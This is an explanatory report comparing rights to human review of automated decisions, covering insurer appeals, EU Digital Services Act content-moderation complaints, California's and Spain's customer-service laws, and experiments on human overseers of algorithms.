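Faster appeals might also lead more people to appeal, since a patient about to leave hospital may see little point in a process that takes a week. The Medicare Rights Center proposes escalating some refusals automatically, so that patients need not ask. Reviewing all 4.1 million refusals in 2024 a second time, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1.4 million hours, or roughly 760 full-time reviewers for 33 million members. Insurers could start with nursing-facility care, where they lose nearly every appeal.

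A cheaper option would be to pay for the care while the appeal is pending, much as American banks must return disputed money during a long investigation. Of the 180 people who appeal, nine lose. At six days each, the insurer would pay for 54 days in a nursing facility for those nine, and the other 171 patients would avoid 1,026 days of waiting. The ratio would worsen if the offer attracted weaker appeals, but more than half of appeals would have to fail before the wasted days outnumbered the useful ones.

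## Appeals against removed posts under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 lets people contest every removal of a post, and platforms may not decide these appeals by software alone. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests for care in 2024, and Facebook removed almost six times as many posts in the EU in the first half of 2025 alone, though losing a post usually matters much less than losing a place in a nursing facility.

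### From the notice to the courts

Suppose Ruth Adeyemi advertises her gardening business on Facebook, and software removes her photo of a client's poppies because it mistakes the picture for an offer of opium.

Under Article 17 of the DSA, Facebook must send Ruth a statement of reasons that gives the facts and the rule behind the removal, any use of software, and the ways to contest it. The public can read these statements in an online database, according to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million of them from eight very large platforms. Ruth learns from her statement that Facebook thinks she is selling drugs, whereas three of the four Uber drivers who sued in Amsterdam never got a specific allegation.

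Article 20 gives a user whose post was removed at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must restore it "without undue delay". Otherwise it must send the user a reasoned decision. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, platforms must make these decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Small companies are exempt from these rules.

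This right covers far more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the decision need not have a significant effect on Ruth, and she can complain even if a person removed the photo. But "supervision" may require less human involvement than Article 22 does.

If Facebook rejects her complaint, Article 21 lets Ruth take the dispute to an independent settlement body that a national regulator has certified. The body must charge her nothing or only a nominal fee, and normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision. Ruth can also go to court at any stage, though few people would sue over one removed picture.

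### How many complaints succeed

In the DSA's first two years, people appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms rather than the law, so reviewers mostly have to interpret company rules.

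Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives detailed figures for the EU from January to June 2025.

| Facebook | Removed posts | Closed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 23.8 million | 108.7 million |
| Share automated | 81% | 97% |
| Complaints | 2.25 million | 3.80 million |
| Contest rate | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Reversals after a complaint | 786,000 | 862,000 |
| Overturn rate | 35% | 23% |
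| Share of all decisions reversed after a complaint | 3.3% | 0.8% |

The rates are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier decisions. Most of the closed accounts had broken rules on "account integrity", which cover things like fake accounts, and people who run fake accounts rarely have a good reason to complain.

The median complaint about Facebook or Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide, which is very fast for human review. Notices from people who think a post is illegal took a median of 9.2 hours, and Meta says staff review all of those by hand. A legal question can take longer than deciding whether a photo shows nudity, so the comparison doesn't prove that software handles most complaints. Meta does not publish how many complaints a person decided, which is the figure that would best show how it applies the rule against solely automated answers.

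The overturn rate varies greatly between rules. Meta reversed 55% of contested removals for nudity, where software had made 94% of the original decisions, but only 17% for bullying and 16% for threats and incitement, where people had made most of the original decisions. Software may make more mistakes than people. Reviewers may also be more willing to overrule a program than a colleague, or nudity may be easier to recheck than an insult.

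TikTok took down about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. Platforms switched to a common reporting format in between, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains, so part of the rise may come from a change in counting.

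TikTok also said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", Social Media Today reported. If the same share held in 2026, about 2.3 million automatic removals in six months were wrong. The number could be much higher if TikTok counted every uncontested removal as correct. In the second half of 2024, TikTok restored almost 1.5 million items after users complained, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025).

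### How many staff the right requires

The table gives a rough estimate of the cost of human review, based on Facebook's figures and the assumptions that a reviewer spends three minutes on each case and works 850 hours in half a year.

| Cases that a person checks | Number in six months | Hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about removed posts | 2.25 million | 113,000 | 133 |
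| All complaints | 10.5 million | 527,000 | 620 |
| Every removed post, before removal | 23.8 million | 1.19 million | 1,400 |
| Every closed account, before closure | 108.7 million | 5.44 million | 6,400 |

"All complaints" also includes complaints about accounts, advertisements and posts that Facebook showed to fewer people, and complaints from people whose reports it had rejected. A small part concerns Instagram, because Meta combines some of the figures.

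Three minutes is enough to review Ruth's poppies but not a long video or a joke in regional slang. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the complaints about removed posts would take about 440 people, and checking each removal beforehand would take about 4,700. Staff already made 19% of the removal decisions, so the extra work would be somewhat smaller.

A company of Meta's size could probably afford to have a person answer every complaint. Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta lists about 1,800 reviewers for the 20 official EU languages that are not widely spoken elsewhere, another 4,600 worldwide for material such as nudity that can be reviewed without language skills, and several thousand more for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Having people check every post before its removal would take more than ten times as many hours as checking the complaints, and spam would stay online until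 someone reviewed it.

The earlier check would help people who never complain, but reviewers would need much more time to find each mistake. If 5% of the 21.5 million uncontested removals were wrong, reviewers would have to look at an average of 20 to find one mistake, which takes an hour at three minutes each. A reviewer who handles only complaints finds a mistake about every nine minutes, because 35% of complaints succeed. An hour seems like a lot to spend saving one holiday photo, but reasonable for saving an account that someone uses to run a business.

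### What is the human for?

The DSA doesn't state why a human should take part in appeals. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman note that the preamble says people should be able to contest decisions "easily and effectively", but not what contesting is meant to achieve. They reject several of the roles for a human listed by Crootof and colleagues as unsuited to social media. They do not believe that a glance at a post by a badly paid worker on another continent serves the user's dignity. They consider preserving moderators' jobs a poor aim because the work is stressful and often distressing. They would keep the human to correct errors and bias and to explain decisions to users.

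Griffin and Stallman conclude that the DSA does not require a person to look at every complaint. They read "supervision" as oversight of the whole complaints system, and note that in the preamble, human review applies to complaint-handling "systems", not complaints. They also expect that moderators would rubber-stamp more decisions if they each had more complaints to handle, because they already work to strict quotas and tend to trust the software. The DSA does almost nothing to regulate moderators' pay or working conditions.

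Their reading of the law is open to doubt. The rule against solely automated means applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", and paragraph 5 is about the reasoned decision that each complainant receives, so Ruth could argue that a person must have been involved in her own case. Their practical argument is stronger. Winning the legal point would help Ruth little if the staff member who handles her complaint has 20 seconds and a quota.

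Instead, they propose that policy experts examine statistically representative samples of decisions and use the findings to improve the software. The experts would need to know what triggered each removal. If a program had confused news about a terrorist attack with propaganda, they could then identify the features that distinguish them. Platforms would also move expert staff to the most urgent problems, such as false claims before a close election, and watch for people who file coordinated complaints to manipulate the system.

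Estimating the error rate from a random sample of removals takes little work. Experts who spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 removals would need about 1,700 hours, the work of two people for half a year. If 5% of all removals were wrong, the rate found in the sample would normally be within half a percentage point of that. As with insurance refusals, the error rate cannot be estimated from complaints alone.

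Checking a sample of uncontested removals might be useful for Facebook's cybersecurity rules. Meta removed almost 1.6 million posts under these rules, and people contested fewer than 3% of the removals. It restored 38,730 posts after 41,393 complaints, an overturn rate of 94%. If even a tenth of the uncontested removals were wrong, Meta should have restored about 154,000 more posts. A sample would show whether the uncontested removals were wrong as often as the contested ones.

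Some platforms already do part of this. Meta says it audits random samples of decisions by software and staff, and that its engineers may investigate if an unusual share of appeals succeeds. Much of its software removes copies of posts that Meta has already judged to break the rules. If one of those judgments was wrong, correcting it prevents the same mistake for every later copy, while thousands of separate reviews might never do so.

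But sampling would not restore Ruth's photo if her case were a rare exception, and the experts would probably never see it. Griffin and Stallman accept that some people need an individual answer. They would let anyone who loses a whole account talk to a human representative, except perhaps in cases of spam and duplicate accounts. On Facebook, that exception would cover most of the 3.8 million complaints about closed accounts. It would also cover an honest person whom software has mistaken for a spammer.

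### Settlement bodies

*The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) reports that nine out-of-court dispute bodies now work together in a network. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest and is free for users. Under the DSA, a platform that loses a dispute pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses does not have to repay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

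Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were within its remit, and it decided almost 10,300. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

The centre made 72% of its decisions without seeing the disputed post or account. It asks the platform for the material and, if nothing arrives within 30 days, can decide for the user by default. The user then wins only formally, since the platform does not have to follow the decision and nobody independent has judged the case. The centre says it hears every week from frustrated users who feel the process has fallen short.

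| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the material | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Removed post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended account | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Harmful post left online | more than 2,100 | 63% |

Platforms' failure to supply the disputed material is worst for suspended accounts, where people have the most to lose. Users sent the centre more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the material in fewer than 100. The centre says platforms sometimes cannot find the post and sometimes claim that repeated rule-breaking falls outside Article 21. YouTube at first supplied nothing. A spokesperson said the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, Black Belt News Network reported. YouTube and the centre later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began supplying posts.

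Platforms often ignore settlement bodies' decisions. Meta reports that these bodies sent it 491 decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025, 295 of which reversed its position. It implemented the decisions in 32% of disputes. RTÉ, citing the centre's earlier report, gives a higher figure of about half of the decisions against Facebook and Instagram, or roughly 100 cases, but this includes only decisions to which Meta had replied by August 2025.

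Few users get as far as a settlement decision. Meta rejected about 1.47 million complaints about removed posts in the same six months. Even if all 491 settlement decisions had concerned removed posts, there would have been only about one for every 3,000 rejected complaints. Many users have never heard of the settlement bodies. In July 2025 the bodies asked TikTok to explain the option more clearly to its users, and TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year. When the centre asked about the changes in December, it got no reply.

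The cases may still be useful as evidence of wider faults. The centre took more than 1,000 disputes from three groups that monitor hate speech, and overruled the platforms in 68% of them. For the Slovak group digiQ, the figure was 84%, mostly for posts in Slovak that automatic filters had missed or that platforms had never assessed. The groups chose which posts to submit, so these are not error rates, but platforms can use them to decide where to look for faults. The centre knows of only a handful of these cases in which a platform followed its decision, so most of the posts are still online.

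### What people lose while they wait

The DSA does not require platforms to restore a post or account while a complaint is pending. When Facebook closes an account, the owner loses access to all of Facebook's services until the complaint succeeds. They can lose contact with friends, years of photos or, if they sell through the platform, their income. A removed post usually matters less, but it can lose its value quickly, for example if it invites people to a demonstration that is over before the post is restored.

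Facebook's median wait of 0.9 hours keeps the loss small for most posts, but the wait becomes serious when the platform's first answer is wrong. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide, and the platform then had to act. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude although the nipples were blurred, as its rules require. The photographer brought a dispute in December 2025 and got the picture back in March 2026.

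Leaving contested posts up until platforms have answered the complaints would be risky, because 65% of complaints about removed posts on Facebook fail and spammers would soon automate theirs. A safer compromise would be to let owners of suspended accounts download their photos and read their messages, but not post, while a complaint is pending. This would protect much of what people fear losing, at little risk to anyone else.

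### Is an automated second look good enough?

The platforms' figures above don't show whether a person decides complaints better than a program, because none of them separates complaints decided by a program from those decided by a person. If a program did as well, the ban on solely automated answers would only add expense. The Facebook figures do show that a quick second look often changes the result, since it reversed more than a third of contested removals in a median time of under an hour.

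Some of Meta's rejections were still wrong. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with Meta in 55% of the 341 disputes over removed Facebook posts in which it saw the material. The people who brought these disputes were unusually persistent, so the rate would not apply to everyone Meta had turned down. The centre also did not know whether a program or a person had judged each complaint for Meta.

A human reviewer has the clearest advantage over software when the complainant can add something new, for instance that the poppies in Ruth's photo grow in a client's border. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals did not let people properly explain themselves or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeals tools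 since the DSA took effect. If the finding is right, the reviewer sees the same photo and caption as the software, and a better image-recognition program might do just as well.

Platforms could test whether a program handles complaints as well as a human reviewer by assigning a few thousand complaints at random to one or the other. Experts would then check both sets of decisions without knowing who or what had made them. A program that matched the reviewers on nudity might still do much worse on insults, where 83% of contested removals on Facebook already stand after a second review.

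## The right to reach a person in customer service

A customer can use a right to reach a person without showing that software made a decision or that the consequences were serious, so it covers many problems that review rights leave out, such as a parcel that never arrived. But a call-centre agent may only be able to look up the account and explain the company's policy, whereas a reviewer in Colorado must be able to override a refusal.

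The writer and activist Cory Doctorow argues in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (2026) that large firms whose customers cannot easily leave often deliberately hold their agents to scripts that seldom solve the problem. He thinks these firms employ agents mainly so that customers have someone to be angry at. He offers no data for this, but a law that guarantees only a conversation would not stop a company from working that way.

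### What California requires from January 2027

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the act applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. It protects people whose account address is in California.

These businesses must let customers ask for a human agent on every channel where they provide customer service, through a menu option or an ordinary request such as typing "agent". A chatbot may answer first, but the company may not present it as human. The duty applies during regular business hours, which under the Act include ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week.

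Once a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect them to an agent within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment that takes place within one business day. Pharmacies may also choose to call back within one business hour.

After the agent answers, the company must try not to keep the customer waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or more than an hour in total. The Act doesn't make clear whether the hour includes the wait before the agent answers. If the hour excludes it, a customer could wait 75 minutes without the company missing any target.

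The Act does not require the agent to be able to solve the problem. It defines an agent as a person who provides customer service or technical support for the company, as an employee or a contractor. In June the state's chamber of commerce asked legislators to clarify whether "any live representative" would be enough, or whether the agent had to be qualified to resolve the issue. The final text does not address this directly, but its definition of an agent suggests that any live representative is enough.

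### How five minutes became fifteen

The bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, first proposed a much stricter limit. In January his office announced that the bill would require companies to provide a live representative within five minutes, by phone or online chat (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The March version also limited total time on hold to ten minutes.

The California Chamber of Commerce called that version "vastly infeasible" in April (CalChamber, 2026). Amendments that month raised the five-minute limit to 15 minutes and the ten-minute limit to an hour, and required only a good-faith effort. They also removed a duty to run a complaints process for customers who could not get through, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show.

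Between April and September, the bill also dropped the customer's choice between waiting and making an appointment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) describes a version that required the company to estimate the wait and offer that choice, and to let the customer choose between text, email and phone. Under the final Act, the company can comply by offering either a quick connection or an appointment, so it can offer only appointments to everyone who calls on a busy morning.

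The Act does not require companies without phone support to start offering it, provided that customers can promptly reach a person in some other way. In June this exception covered companies that had no phone line on 1 January 2026. The final text moved the date to 1 January 2027, so a company could close its phone line in the autumn of 2026 and still qualify.

### Exemptions and enforcement

The Act exempts credit reporting agencies, so it does not help Marcus Bell reach someone at Experian about a debt he doesn't owe. It also exempts hospitals' communications about care, billing and insurance. Telephone and water services are exempt if they comply with the state regulator's service rules. The Act does not exempt electricity companies, although Doctorow lists utilities among the exempted businesses, which he calls the worst offenders.

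The definition of services may create a further gap because it leaves out services "that offer a free option" along with a chance to pay later. Read literally, this might exclude paying subscribers to a music service that has a free version, though legislators probably meant only to spare companies from staffing phone lines for people who pay nothing.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the Act directly. A company is liable for up to $5,000 for its first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the Act does not define what counts as one violation. A company that answers 1,000 calls late in a badly staffed month could owe almost $10 million if each late answer is a violation, but at most $5,000 if the whole month is one. CalChamber asked legislators to rule out penalties per call, but they did not.

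A missed deadline does not prove a violation either, because a company meets the good-faith test by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. To prove one, a prosecutor would probably need the company's staffing plans and records of waiting times, but the Act does not require companies to keep such records. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, pointed out the same weakness in the March version of the bill. Customers can't easily gather the evidence themselves because, as Doctorow notes, California law forbids recording a call without the other side's consent.

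According to the National Law Review, some customers will probably also try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people base a claim on the breach of another statute. They would have to show that they lost money or property, and time spent on hold may not be enough.

### One double charge under two rules

Suppose Marcus lives in California and buys a $180 drill from a large online retailer. On Monday 1 March 2027 he notices that the retailer has charged him twice. When he asks its chatbot about the second charge, it tells him how to return a drill.

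Marcus types "agent" at ten o'clock. Under AB 1609, someone must try to answer by 10:15 or offer him an appointment by Tuesday. The agent sees two charges and one delivery and agrees that something is wrong, but only the billing department can issue refunds. After a 12-minute wait in the billing queue, a second employee tells Marcus that the department will "look into it". The retailer has met every target in the Act, but Marcus is still $180 short and hasn't been told when he will hear back. His bank may have to investigate under the federal rules on payment errors, but that is a separate claim.

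Suppose the law instead gives the retailer five days to refund a duplicate charge, but doesn't require it to let customers reach a person. Marcus reports the charge through a form. A program finds two payments for one order number and refunds one that afternoon. The retailer saves the cost of the call. It also has a reason to check all its other orders the same way, because it will owe refunds to anyone else who complains.

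The deadline works less well if the retailer's records show two orders. Perhaps Marcus clicked twice and the warehouse lost the second drill, or his daughter ordered one for herself. The program treats both orders as valid sales and refuses the refund within minutes. Marcus needs someone who can ask what happened, check with the warehouse and approve the refund. AB 1609 gets him only someone who can ask what happened, unless the retailer chooses to give its agents more authority.

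### Laws that join a person to a remedy

California had already combined the two approaches for food delivery. AB 578, in force since 1 January 2026, requires apps such as DoorDash and Uber Eats to give a full refund if an order does not arrive or the wrong one does. According to CalMatters' *AB 578* (2025), the app may refuse if the customer caused the failure or if it finds evidence that the request may be fraudulent. If only part of the order arrives, the customer pays only for that part.

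The app may let software handle the complaint first, but it must promptly connect the customer to a person if the software can't resolve it. The law sets what the customer is entitled to, so the customer and that person mainly have disputed facts to discuss, such as whether the driver went to the wrong door. According to Tasting Table's *California Cracks Down On Food Delivery Apps In 2026*, the refund must be money, not credit for another order.

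The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 578 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists Uber among the bill's supporters. TechNet, a technology trade group, and CalChamber opposed it because customers might falsely claim that items were missing from their orders. Legislators responded by adding protection against fraud. Automatic refunds are open to the same abuse as the provisional credit that American banks give, and although each loss is small, a customer can order food every day.

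Contact Center Pipeline, a trade magazine, suggests that similar rules could follow for cancelled travel, subscriptions and billing disputes. The model would suit some disputes better than others. It is easy to establish whether an airline cancelled a flight, but a dispute over an insurance claim may depend on what caused a leak.

Spain's Law 10/2025 goes further by covering most of the economy. BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), the official text, says in its preamble that companies may use AI but that customers must be able to reach a trained person if they wish. The law applies to companies with at least 250 employees, and to smaller ones with turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. It also covers providers of basic services, whatever their size. For banks and insurers, the financial sector's own rules take priority.

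The Spanish legislature said it passed the law because consumer authorities were receiving many complaints that companies could have settled themselves. It also said that people called repeatedly and spoke to untrained staff who gave them different and sometimes contradictory answers.

A customer who asks for a person by phone must get one within three minutes in 95% of cases on average, according to Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026). An unhappy customer can also ask for a supervisor, who is more likely to have the power to fix the problem. Because the target is an average, a company that gets 100,000 requests a month can leave 5,000 people waiting longer than three minutes, and those waits may all fall on Monday mornings.

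Spain also sets deadlines for resolving complaints. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a guide by a certification company, lists limits of 15 working days for complaints and five days for wrongful charges. In Spain, Marcus would have an answer about his drill by 8 March at the latest, even if only working days count. The answer might be wrong, but he would at least have a decision to contest.

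| Law | Reaching a person | Fixing the problem |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | No duty |
| California, AB 578 (food delivery) | Promptly, if software fails | Full refund for a missing or wrong order |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Three minutes in 95% of phone requests | Answer in 15 working days, or five days for a wrongful charge |

Neither of the two broad laws has been tested yet. Companies in Spain have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to KPMG (2026), and AB 1609 takes effect four days later.

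### New York City and the European Union

New York City proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would require businesses to offer a single button or command for reaching a person. The rule would also require them to keep records of every automated interaction for three years, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. The records would fill the gap in California's law by letting an inspector see when customers asked for a person and what happened next. Companies would also have to protect a large store of private conversations.

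The EU has no general equivalent. Its consumer law requires online sellers to give customers a phone number and an email address before a purchase, but sets no deadline for answering and does not require that a person answer. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools, but it also sets no deadline.

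A more specific rule covers financial services sold at a distance. Under a 2023 directive that member states had to apply from 19 June 2026, customers dealing with an online tool such as a chatbot can ask for human intervention before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The right is part of the seller's duty to explain the product, so it would help someone who doesn't understand a loan's interest rate, but it wouldn't oblige Ruth Adeyemi's bank to unfreeze her account.

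The European Commission consulted in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law for online services, and planned to propose it in the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text, so any duty in it would not take effect for years.

### Customers in loops, agents in a hurry

The Communications Workers of America, the union that sponsored AB 1609, argues that chatbots leave customers repeating themselves to software that cannot understand a complicated problem. Other unions told the Senate that people lose hours of work trying to sort out an appointment or check on a prescription. The unions also say they want to protect jobs. A law can both help customers and protect jobs, but these aims can conflict. For example, requiring staff to answer every duplicate-charge complaint would preserve jobs but slow down refunds.

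In its June letter, CalChamber (2026) objected that time limits would push agents to value speed over care. An agent with a long queue may skip a security question and hand an account to an impostor. Verifying a customer's identity often requires documents, which a secure website may handle better than a phone call. Companies also need to answer urgent calls, such as reports of fraud, before others.

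The final Act addresses some of these objections. Its time limit applies only to waiting, so agents can take as long as they need once a conversation starts. A company can also give an appointment to someone with a routine question while it answers a fraud report at once. Managers who don't hire enough people may still press agents to finish quickly, but that pressure exists in any call centre with a queue.

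CalChamber and the Reason Foundation also objected that companies would have to staff for their busiest moments. How many agents they would need depends on the rule. Suppose 900 customers ask for a person in the first hour of a ten-hour day and 600 in each later hour. If every conversation takes six minutes, an agent can help ten people an hour.

| Longest wait the rule allows | Agents needed in the first hour |
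|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| 5 minutes | 84 |
| 15 minutes | 72 |
| Appointment later the same day | 63 |

With 72 agents, 180 people are still queuing when the hour ends, and the last of them waits 15 minutes. With appointments, the company can spread the extra calls over the rest of the day and needs only 63 agents, three more than it would need without a rush. Real calls arrive less evenly, so each figure should be a little higher. The objection is weak against the final Act, though it was fairly strong against the five-minute version.

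Doctorow replies more bluntly that companies can avoid the expense by making fewer mistakes. A staffing rule does make errors more expensive. If a fault double-charges 10,000 people and half of them call for six minutes each, the company pays for 500 hours of work. That gives it some reason to fix the fault for everyone, though less than having to return the money would.

The Reason Foundation would drop the time limit and judge companies by whether they resolve problems, with or without a human. This suits Marcus's case better than AB 1609 does, because getting $180 matters more to him than talking to someone. But resolution is hard to measure, because a customer who gives up looks much the same in a company's records as one whose problem was resolved. Someone other than the company would have to ask customers whether they got what they were owed.

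### What is known about human and AI agents

Legislators had survey evidence that customers prefer people to automated service. The Assembly committee cites a 2024 paper by the polling company Ipsos, in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35% said that chatbots solved their problems effectively. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) cites a Data for Progress study in which 70% of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating, and says of chatbots that "everybody hates them".

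These surveys record opinions, and some concern software much weaker than today's. They also don't show whether the people who disliked chatbots got better results from staff. A customer may prefer a sympathetic agent over a program, even if only the program can issue a refund, and then change their mind when no refund arrives.

The Senate analysis includes another survey relevant to the 15-minute limit, though it comes from an executive writing about the market their company serves. Of 594 consumers, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more, about 13% of everyone asked. If the answers reflect what people do, most customers would give up before the Act's 15 minutes ran out.

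Companies that build or use AI agents report much better results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that AI customer service "does not make mistakes". That is false of any current system, and OpenAI sells the technology. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. It also reported that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, that satisfaction scores matched those of human agents, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

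Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profits that year, or roughly $1.50 per chat. Nobody outside the company checked these numbers, and the assistant may have received the easier questions. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

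Independent researchers have better evidence on people who work with AI than on AI working alone. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided what to send. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents improved most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers also asked for a manager less often.

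The study used an early language model, so a current one might help more, or might do as well without the human agent. A fair comparison would randomly assign customers with the same kind of problem to a person, an AI agent or a person using AI, and give all three the same power to issue refunds. Otherwise a company could make its chatbot look better than its staff by letting only the chatbot issue refunds.

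## What experiments show about human reviewers

Lawmakers in Europe, Colorado and California have assumed that a trained person with enough authority will notice when software is wrong. Researchers have tested that assumption in laboratories, in recruitment and on a child-welfare hotline. Most studied people who approve or change a machine's output before it takes effect. An appeal differs because the affected person can supply facts the machine never had.

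### Approving a decision and reconsidering it

Suppose Ruth Adeyemi's bank flags 1,000 accounts for freezing, 50 of which belong to honest customers. An employee who checks every flag recognises half of the honest customers but mistakes 4% of the fraudsters for honest people. The bank could instead freeze all 1,000 accounts and have the same employee review appeals. Suppose 100 customers appeal, 30 of them honest.

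| | Checking every flag first | Answering appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts reviewed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Honest customers among them | 50 | 30 |
| Honest customers cleared | 25 | 15 |
| Fraudsters cleared by mistake | 38 | 3 |

If the employee checks every flag, they fix 25 mistakes and make 38 new ones, so the bank would make fewer errors by accepting the software's decisions. If the same employee answers appeals instead, they fix 15 mistakes and make three, because a larger share of the appealed decisions are wrong. Review reduces errors only when *h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of cases that the software got wrong, *h* is the share of those that the reviewer reverses, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. For the appeals,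 the reviewer needs to be only a little more than twice as likely to do so.

Total errors are not the only thing that matters, because the employee who checks every flag clears ten more honest customers, and does so before they lose access to their money. But checking every flag gets harder to justify as the software improves and *e* falls. The example also assumes that the employee has the same evidence whether checking every flag or hearing appeals. On appeal, Ruth would send her invoice, which should help the employee tell her from a fraudster.

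### Reviewers who made predictions worse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people could not reliably do what any of these policies expected. For example, police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

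Green also worries that a nominal human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a bad algorithm. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before they start.

Green extends the criticism to people's right to human intervention after a decision. Green objects to the delay and the burden of asking, and also expects reviewers to be poor at correcting decisions. The evidence for that expectation comes mostly from people who judged a machine's output without new information from anyone, so it applies less to reviewers who receive some, such as an invoice.

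In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, over half of them students at a technical university, to predict how American high school students had done in a national maths test. Each participant judged 20 students from profiles of nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, and could earn more by predicting well. They chose whether to get help from a statistical model's estimates or another person's. The researchers had matched the two sets of estimates almost exactly and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

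Participants who had to accept the model's estimates unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could change the estimates chose it seven percentage points more often and were more confident in their final predictions. But those predictions were slightly worse, missing the students' true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

These participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they changed the least accurate quarter slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%) and by smaller amounts, whereas a useful reviewer would change the least accurate estimates more often and by more.

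This result is less surprising given that participants saw the same nine facts as the model. If a student with an unpromising profile had a gifted private tutor, the model would be badly wrong, and participants would have no way to tell. The experiment suggests that a second opinion on the same evidence adds little. It doesn't show what participants would have done with new evidence, such as a letter from the student's maths teacher.

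### Call workers who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 using public records. The tool flagged a case if the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged case. For a time, a technical fault made the tool read some records as zero and display wrong scores.

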